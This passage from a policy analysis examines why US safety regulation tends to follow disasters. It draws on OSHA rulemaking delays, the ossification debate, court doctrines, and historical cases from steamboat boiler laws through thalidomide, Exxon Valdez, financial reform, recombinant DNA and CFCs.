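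Officials and outside experts blamed the delays partly on procedures that Congress and presidents had added since 1980. For instance, consulting panels of small businesses adds about eight months. They also blamed the courts, which demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. Another cause they gave was changing priorities, since the official who runs OSHA typically stays for about three years. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 staff in its standards office to a rule on ergonomic injuries, instead of the usual five or so, and other rules had to wait. Congress cancelled the ergonomics rule within months of OSHA completing it.

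These explanations come from interviews, and the dates don't fit all of them. OSHA's average time to issue a rule rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. It should have risen steadily if accumulating procedures were the main cause. One of the auditors admitted in EHS Today's *GAO Chief* that in some cases they could not tell why OSHA took so long. Several rules still unfinished in 2012 also took a very long time. OSHA began work on silica dust in 1997 and issued the final rule in 2016, and it began work on beryllium in 2000 and issued that rule in 2017.

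OSHA is unusually slow, however. It takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation to adopt a rule, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

Many legal scholars think that rulemaking in general has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies struggle to regulate at all. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against some 2,700 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking had slowed. The department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them before 1976, but only about 65% afterwards. However, it still finished roughly 90% within two years, and only 17 rules in the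 whole period took five years or more. It also completed almost the same share of its proposals as before, 88% compared with 89%.

The extra time also led to fuller explanations. The average final rule from the Interior Department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, largely because officials now had to explain their decisions and answer comments. Yackee and Yackee found no sign in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012) that procedures had systematically hampered federal agencies since 1983. Their survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), suggests that states also make rules quickly.

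Richard Pierce, a law professor who defends the ossification thesis, objects in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014) that the Interior study starts counting too late. Courts expect a proposed rule to be almost final, so agencies do much of the work before publishing it. He also points out that most rules are uncontroversial, whereas the thesis concerns rules with high stakes. He estimates that the whole process takes six to eight years.

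The OSHA data support Pierce's first objection. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA proposed anything, so measuring from the proposal leaves out more than half the wait. But six to eight years looks too long as a general estimate, even for important rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules, roughly those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

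| Rules | When the clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposed rule | About 90% within 2 years |
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | First listing on the regulatory agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| Economically significant rules, EPA | First listing on the regulatory agenda | Almost 4 years on average |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Proposed rule | 3 years 3 months on average |
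| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | 7 years 9 months on average |

These figures exclude rules that an agency was too discouraged to attempt. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson found that the EPA generally finished rules within one and a half to two years, but warned that the agency might look fast because it was avoiding contentious ones. A routine rule evidently doesn't take very long, but a binding safety rule for a whole industry would probably take several years, and longer at an agency like OSHA.

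### What the courts allow

Agencies can move much faster in an emergency. In most years between 2013 and 2025, they issued ten or fewer major rules without first publishing a proposal. In 2020 they issued 45, by GAO's count. They issued 55 such rules in response to Covid-19, sometimes because Congress had told them to skip the comment stage.

Emergency powers are harder to use against a harm that lies mostly in the future. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without the usual process if workers face "grave danger". In 1983 it used this power to lower the limit for asbestos, estimating that six months of the stricter limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The asbestos industry sued, and a court struck down the standard, partly because it found the projection too uncertain. According to GAO, OSHA had issued nine emergency standards by then, and courts suspended or overturned five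 of them in whole or in part. OSHA did not issue another until the COVID-19 pandemic.

OSHA's ordinary rules face a similar problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the agency's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because OSHA had not first found that existing exposures posed a "significant risk". Agencies can meet such a test without waiting for deaths, but it is easier to meet when people have already fallen ill, so in this respect American law favors reacting to harm over anticipating it.

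The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. An agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In November 2021, OSHA relied on a 1970 statute to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later because Congress had not clearly authorised so broad a public-health measure. The Court set out the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

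In 2024 the Court also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. This change applies to smaller questions as well. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns to end similar deference in state courts, says the doctrine tipped the scales in favor of federal agencies. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

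These rulings make it risky to apply an old statute to a new technology. In 1944, for example, Congress let public-health officials make rules to prevent the spread of disease. During the pandemic, officials used that law to stop landlords from evicting tenants, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that they had probably exceeded their authority. A department could use the same law to make every DNA seller screen orders. Screening is closer to disease control than a ban on evictions is, and the industry may be too small for the question to count as major. Even so, the department could spend years writing a rule and then lose in court.

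A president who wants results sooner therefore has good reason to use executive orders or funding conditions instead, as in the November 2026 DNA screening policy. Presidents used such tools long before these rulings, but the rulings have strengthened the incentive to do so.

### Organised opposition

Suppose that testing would cost five battery manufacturers $10 million a year each and would be worth $1 a year to each of 100 million households. The benefits are twice the costs. But each manufacturer has $10 million a year at stake and therefore good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar. The economist Mancur Olson made this general argument in 1965. The long procedure adds to the manufacturers' advantage, because supporters have to win at every stage, while the manufacturers can kill the measure by persuading one committee chair, 41 senators or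 a judge.

It is hard to measure how much lobbying delays rules. Companies lobby hardest when they expect a close fight, so comparing heavily lobbied bills with other bills is misleading. There is also no record of the bills that nobody introduced because they seemed hopeless. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that were being lobbied in Washington. Policy had not changed on more than half of them after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together. Money may still matter, since existing policy may already reflect what wealthy groups won in the past.

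Researchers can study influence on agencies more directly because written comments are public. In 2006, Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. This finding concerns the content of rules and doesn't show how long they take.

DNA synthesis companies have supported screening requirements that would apply to them, so their lobbying is unlikely to be the main reason Congress hasn't passed any.

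### Symptom or cause

These obstacles suggest that crisis-driven politics may be a symptom of slowness rather than its cause. Officials may notice the danger and try to act, but too many people can block them, and only a disaster persuades enough of those people to agree. Both explanations predict that laws will follow disasters, so a list of such laws can't show which is right. They call for different remedies, however. Better warnings would help if officials' attention is scarce, but would achieve little if a committee chair already understands the danger and opposes the bill.

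What people tried before the disaster is more informative, as in the battery example. Disagreement, rather than lack of attention, seems to have held up a federal privacy law. The Equifax and Cambridge Analytica scandals had given Congress plenty of reason to act. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) notes that members of both parties wanted some kind of privacy law but disagreed about issues such as liability and whether to override state laws. The institute, which favors light regulation, expects the same disputes to obstruct a broad AI law.

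Attention matters too, especially inside agencies. In 1968 a mine explosion in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a mine-safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department's agencies tended to make more rules when members of Congress mentioned those agencies more often. These increases didn't require a simpler rulemaking procedure.

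Other cases are harder to interpret because attention and procedure changed together. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and these took about 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. But Congress presumably set deadlines for hazards it cared about, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. The response to Covid-19 is hard to interpret for the same reason, since officials were alarmed and could also skip steps.

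Case studies of slow rules can't settle the matter either. A rule may spend a year in White House review because the reviewers are slow or because the agency is divided over it. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) makes this point and cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any association between White House review and how long a rule took.

Better evidence would isolate one factor at a time. Researchers could compare bills that received similar attention but passed through different numbers of committees, or study what happened when a legislature removed a veto without any disaster, as European governments did in 1987. They could also time each stage before and after a disaster. If a bill that had been stuck for years passes within months, but the agency then takes seven more years to write the rule, the disaster has removed only the delay in passing the bill.

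## What disasters have produced

Steamboats were the first thing the federal government regulated for safety. The explosion usually credited with prompting the law happened after the Senate had passed a bill. Several later safety laws have a similar history.

### Steamboats and the Acts of 1838 and 1852

In 1824 a boiler on the *Aetna* burst in New York harbor and killed 13 people. The House considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill died soon after leaving committee (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. Again no law followed, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers worked until 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory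 that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Meanwhile, a bill for federally funded inspections failed in 1832.

President Van Buren urged Congress to act, and the Senate passed a bill in early 1838. On 25 April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that only 117 of more than 300 passengers survived, which would mean a higher toll. The House then passed the bill, and it became law on 7 July.

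The Act was weak. Local judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act set no standard for passing or failing one. The inspector's only pay for the job was $5 per inspection, which came from the boat's owner. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without putting it under pressure. Under the Act, an explosion also counted in court as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

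Congress passed a much stronger Act on 30 August 1852. In the eight months before it, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That figure may be too high. The data that Langlois and colleagues use imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so most of the 700 would have had to die elsewhere. Under the new Act, federal inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it. Western boat owners wanted the change, partly because the government would now pay for inspections.

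Langlois and colleagues tested whether either law made travel safer by comparing the number of explosions each year with the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Boats were getting safer long before Congress acted. The rate fell from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to 24 in 1838 and 8 in 1852. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect on this trend, but the 1852 Act apparently reduced explosions further. If the earlier trend had continued from 1853 to 1860, the rate would have been about 2.7 times as high as it was.

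The explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below by 1860, so the law may mostly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Better pumps and gauges were also spreading around 1850, and with only 36 years of data it is hard to separate their effect from the law's. Still, the first law came 14 years after the *Aetna* exploded and did little, and the one that seems to have worked came 14 years after that.

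### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether it was safe. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Selling an untested medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they didn't.

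The FDA had been asking for a stronger law for years. Its own history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, lists what it wanted in the early 1930s, including a ban on false claims for drugs, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising. A Senate committee held hearings on the proposals in 1933, 1934 and 1935, and a House subcommittee heard testimony on 12 days in the summer of 1935. The Senate had passed a bill twice before the deaths. One obstacle was a dispute over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising. The book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups.

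After the deaths, mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It was the first American law to require companies to test drugs before selling them, as the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* notes. A company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so ACSH exaggerates when it claims that the law gave the agency almost unlimited control over new drugs.

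It is less clear than it seems that the deaths caused the law. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) re-examine the case in light of what they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulatory statutes follow tragedies or scandals. On this account, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry forces politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin point out that the supposed triggers vary widely and include a novel about meatpacking (*The Jungle*), a sudden gas leak, and an epidemic of birth defects that took years to emerge. A category this broad will fit most laws, because something shocking has usually happened in the years before a law passes.

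The deaths seem to have influenced what the law required more than whether Congress would pass one. Some law was probably coming anyway, because the Senate had passed its bill again in March 1937, months before anyone took the elixir. In March 1938 Congress removed another obstacle by settling the dispute over advertising, giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission. That dispute had nothing to do with untested drugs, though the deaths may have hurried the settlement. The earlier bills had concentrated on labels, claims and inspections, and the requirement to show that a drug is safe before selling it entered the legislation after the deaths.

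### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors often gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children around the world were born with severe defects, typically missing or shortened limbs, and many died. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961.

The United States largely escaped harm from thalidomide. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile, the company gave tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, and the usual count of affected American births is 17. For Americans, thalidomide was mostly a warning shot, an incident that shows a danger without causing its full harm. It was also a success for the 1938 law, which had given Kelsey the power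 to refuse the application.

Congress was already considering a bill aimed at other problems in the drug industry. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly because he thought companies used patents to overcharge and sold drugs that didn't work. By early summer 1962, opponents in the Senate had removed much of his bill. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and on 10 October President Kennedy signed a strengthened version of the bill.

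The new law required companies to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve each drug rather than let it onto the market by default after 60 days. Researchers generally had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. The approval and consent requirements fit the thalidomide case reasonably well. The effectiveness requirement fits it badly, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. That requirement came from Kefauver's investigation and passed because of the disaster. His proposal to make companies license their patents to competitors, which the industry fought hardest, failed despite the disaster.

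### Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Nobody died in the grounding, but the oil reached more than a thousand miles of shoreline and killed perhaps 250,000 seabirds. Exxon spent around $2 billion on the cleanup.

Members of Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to replace a patchwork of laws on who pays for oil spills. The danger was plain by December 1976, when the tanker *Argo Merchant* broke up off Massachusetts and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil. The bills kept failing because the House wanted federal law to override stricter state laws and key senators didn't. In 1986 Congress created a fund to pay for cleanups, but it didn't pass the legislation needed to use it.

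After the Alaskan spill, the final bill passed both houses with no votes against it, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. The Act let states keep their stricter laws, raised the limits on shipowners' liability, opened the fund and required companies to plan for large spills. It also required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull doesn't necessarily let the oil out, and gave owners until as late as 2015 to retire single-hulled tankers. A double hull would probably have reduced the Alaskan spill but not prevented it.

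### How long each law took

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a stuck valve and the operators' mistaken response led to a partial meltdown. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power. The gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded by requiring American plants to disclose their hazardous chemicals and local officials to plan for leaks. By then, a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had sent more than a hundred people to hospital.

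| Case | First credible warning | Triggering event | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, first Act | 1824, *Aetna* explosion | April 1838, *Moselle* explosion | July 1838 | October 1838 |
| Steamboats, second Act | 1824, *Aetna* explosion | Explosions of 1851–52 | August 1852 | 1853 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1933, FDA seeks a new law | Autumn 1937, 105 deaths | June 1938 | New drugs at once, most of the rest in 1939 |
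| Thalidomide | 1959–60, Senate hearings on the drug industry | July 1962, American press reports | October 1962 | 1962–63, with reviews of older drugs into the 1980s |
| Exxon Valdez | December 1976, *Argo Merchant* spill | March 1989, Alaskan spill | August 1990 | From 1990, with old tankers retired by 2015 |
| Three Mile Island | September 1977, Davis-Besse incident | March 1979, partial meltdown | August 1980, emergency-planning rule | November 1980 |
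| Bhopal | 1982, company audit of the plant | December 1984, gas leak | October 1986 | 1987–88 |

Some of the warning dates are debatable. The Senate hearings of 1959 and 1960, for example, were a warning about weak drug laws in general, since nobody yet knew that thalidomide caused birth defects. But even with generous adjustments to the dates, most of the delay in the four main cases came before the triggering event. Congress then took between ten weeks and 17 months to act.

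In all four cases, people could see what had caused the harm, they could blame a particular industry, and someone had already written a bill. These conditions help Congress pass a law quickly, because it doesn't have to work out what happened or invent a remedy. An AI-assisted biological attack might meet only the last condition. Investigators would first have to establish whether the outbreak was deliberate, and then whether an AI system had contributed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on its final suspect.

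The waiting bills are also evidence on whether reactive policymaking makes the system slow. Congress knew about exploding boilers, bad medicines and oil spills well before the events that prompted legislation. It had held hearings and sometimes passed bills in one house. Disagreement over property rights, advertising and state law held the bills up until disasters made it harder to go on disagreeing. This fits the view that disasters get measures past veto points better than the view that nobody had noticed the problem. However, low public interest may have allowed the disagreements to last so long.

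### Disasters that changed little

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. They used a software flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. The cause was clear, the company was easy to blame, and privacy bills had been circulating in Congress for years. Congress acted on one point, with a banking law of May 2018 that let people freeze their credit files for free, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their name. But disagreement about whether to override state laws helped to block a comprehensive federal privacy law, as it had blocked the oil-spill bills until 1989.

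One difference is that television could show dying seabirds, while most people whose data the hackers took never noticed any harm. But visibility can't explain every failure. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

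Lists of disasters that led to laws leave out cases like these. Suppose that 200 disasters occur, that a bill is ready for 100 of them, and that laws follow ten of those 100 and two of the rest. Having a bill ready makes a law five times as likely, but 90 of the 100 disasters with a bill ready still produce no law. A historian who studies only the 12 laws will find that ten had a bill waiting, and might wrongly conclude that a disaster plus a bill produces a law.

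The rates and mileages that Langlois and colleagues give work out to about 240 boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852, and Congress passed two major safety laws in that time. The *Moselle* explosion is famous partly because a law followed it. The four cases above are also well known for the laws that came after them, so they show how a disaster can get a law passed but not how often one does.

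### Whether crisis laws are any good

A law written in a crisis could still be a bad law. The longest-running debate about this concerns finance. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the global financial crisis.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that such laws are mostly made in ignorance. Legislators who want to be re-elected can't be seen to do nothing, but nobody yet knows what caused the crisis. So Congress adopts proposals designed for other problems, Romano writes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that the board committee overseeing a company's audit consist of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she found four studies of whether such committees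 improved company performance, and none showed that they did. The rule was meant to prevent false accounts, so performance is an imperfect test of it, but Romano also finds little evidence that the Act's rules reduced audit failures.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to undo, since repealing a law means getting past the same veto points as passing one. Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a law expires after five or six years unless Congress renews it. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and how the law has worked. She cites the 35 state legislatures that adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. The few studies of these reviews were mostly favorable, but they rely largely on qualitative judgments.

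John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this remedy would give the advantage back to the industry. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he starts from the same imbalance in lobbying as the battery example. Investors are scattered and poorly organised, so banks normally win. A crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise investors, and a reform passes. Then the public loses interest, agencies enforce the law less firmly, and Congress weakens it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but says the industry usually gets those removed quickly, and that waiting for a calmer time would mean no reform.

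A sunset clause would also reverse the effect of veto points. Normally, 41 senators can protect a law by blocking its repeal, but if the law expires on a fixed date, they can end it by blocking its renewal, at a time when few voters remember why it passed. Whether that is good depends on how often crisis laws are mistaken, which Romano and Coffee disagree about.

Romano's own evidence suggests that haste is only part of the problem. She compares Congress with the central bankers and regulators who negotiate the Basel accords, international rules on how much capital banks must hold. These experts usually take years and face much less media pressure, but Romano argues that they still did badly because their rules encouraged banks everywhere to hold the mortgage assets that later collapsed. She concludes that financial markets change too quickly and unpredictably for anyone to regulate them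 with confidence. If so, calm deliberation isn't a reliable remedy for poor regulation either, though periodic review might be.

### How the laws of 2002 and 2010 fared

The most disputed part of Sarbanes-Oxley is section 404(b), which makes a company pay an outside auditor to check its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), regulators repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which was also passed in response to a crisis. Congress exempted many newly listed companies in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, exempted more companies with low revenues in 2020.

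Romano and Coffee disagree about the early part of this history. Romano says it took eight years to exempt only the smallest companies from a badly designed rule. Coffee agrees that the rule cost small companies too much, but says Congress and regulators cut it back quickly.

The evidence on whether the rule is worth its cost is also mixed. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. It also examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. This supports the rule only weakly, because the sample is small and exempt companies tend to be smaller, which could explain their weaker controls. Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that a company can have strong controls and still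 publish false figures.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further and require the auditor's check only for companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares for two years running, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* estimates that this would exempt about 80% of public companies. An exemption that broad looks more like the erosion Coffee predicted, although it has taken 24 years, whereas relief for only the smallest companies could be seen as correcting a mistake.

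Romano and Coffee can both cite Dodd-Frank in support of their views. The Act ordered agencies to write about 400 rules, and by its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano objects that Congress gave the agencies little guidance, and that the Act ignored Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies at the center of the crisis. Coffee agrees that the two companies were treated leniently, but in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) he argues that this happened because easy mortgages were popular with both parties. If he is right, better information wouldn't have led Congress to treat the companies more strictly.

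Coffee also lists ways in which the parts that did pass were later weakened or never carried out. Agencies drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. They also loosened the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The Act applied its strictest supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in the same law that made credit freezes free. Coffee thinks the first figure was probably too low and the second may be too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $210 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's review attributed the failure partly to the looser rules and supervision that followed the 2018 law, as well as to the bank's own management.

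Romano later tested some of these ideas with data in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024). She found that Congress passed ten of 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. Such periods cover only about a quarter of those years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in them as at other times. Still, the other 15 laws passed outside those periods. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, in *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), used a different measure of importance and concluded that the idea that crises drive legislation fits laws on stocks and other securities well, but banking laws much less.

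Romano also counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "prohibited". The crisis laws contained an average of 1,220, and the other laws contained an average of 339. In federal banking regulations, the number of such words has risen for a century with only a few brief dips. Romano takes this as evidence against Coffee's cycle, in which regulation should fall substantially after each rise.

Word counts are a poor test of that, however. Raising a threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion frees many banks from a rule without removing the word "shall" anywhere, and writing an exemption can add words. Romano acknowledges that agencies can also deregulate by enforcing a rule less strictly. The rulebook could therefore keep growing while its most important restrictions apply to fewer companies. Romano's point about clutter and Coffee's point about lost protection would then both be right.

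Coffee's comparison with Europe suggests that it may be hard both to pass rules quickly after a crisis and to keep them. The European Union took longer than the United States to pass reforms after 2008, but by 2018 it had undone far fewer of them. He suggests this is because no single party can take control of the EU in one election, whereas in the United States a party that wins both Congress and the presidency can legislate soon after a crisis, and its opponents can start dismantling the reforms when they win.

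## When the United States acted before harm

The United States has sometimes adopted safety rules without first suffering a disaster like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In the 1970s the federal government restricted genetic engineering and the use of CFCs in most spray cans because scientists had argued that they might be dangerous. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers, though few people could show they had suffered it. The government has also acted early and been wrong, as in 1976, when it tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived.

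### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into the bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until scientists could meet to discuss the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

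Scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) describe almost unanimous agreement that every experiment needed both physical and biological containment. Physical containment means equipment and rooms that keep organisms in, and biological containment means working with weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

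The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued Guidelines for it in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, matched to the estimated danger, and prohibited some experiments. Nobody had yet shown that the research could produce a dangerous organism. Compliance was a condition of funding, so a university that ignored the Guidelines risked its grants. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies funding the research also adopted them and that most companies chose to comply.

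Most people expected a statute to follow, but members of Congress introduced about 16 bills over a few years and none became law. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of a Harvard laboratory, and Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some work while a citizens' board studied it. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the city let the work resume in February 1977, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Scientists feared that every city would write its own rules.

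Preemption was one obstacle, as it was for the oil-spill bills. The House version would have overridden local rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The danger had also come to look smaller, because new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could barely survive in people. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, the bills were advancing just as some of the scientists who had raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe. In June 1977, 137 delegates to a scientific conference wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Officials also considered using the 1944 disease-control law that later failed to support the pandemic eviction ban. They thought this would be legal, but many disliked the precedent.

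The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA Guidelines in December 1978 after a long fight. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the health secretary received a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum".

The government acted on a warning rather than a disaster. The warning came from the people who knew the most about the research and had the most to lose by stopping it, which made them easy to believe. They also depended on an agency, the NIH, that could act without Congress. Because the bills failed, private companies were free to ignore the Guidelines, but the NIH was also able to loosen them after two and a half years, which would have been much harder with a statute. No known epidemic has come from this research. That could be because the containment worked or because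 the original danger was slight, and later evidence mostly supports the slight danger.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

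No one had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs when Molina and Rowland warned at a press conference that losing 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States. They called for a ban on CFC sprays.

Aerosol sprays were a convenient target because they accounted for roughly half of American CFC use and had ready substitutes, such as roll-on deodorant. Many shoppers switched before any federal rule required it. In March 1978, less than four years after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer appeared, federal agencies used existing statutes to ban nearly all CFC sprays. Refrigerators and insulating foam were harder to regulate because the substitutes for CFCs were worse. The Environmental Protection Agency raised the idea of limiting those uses in 1980, but the next administration shelved it.

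International talks led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed countries to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut their use of CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

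The Montreal Protocol looks more like a reaction than an act of foresight if the discovery of the ozone hole brought it about. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says world leaders acted quickly after the discovery. The Rapid Transition Alliance, a campaign group, also attributes the treaty to the hole, along with the substitutes that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had developed by 1986. Benedick (2005), the lead American negotiator, disagrees. He told a Senate committee that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. There was also no evidence that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground, and the available measurements showed a decrease.

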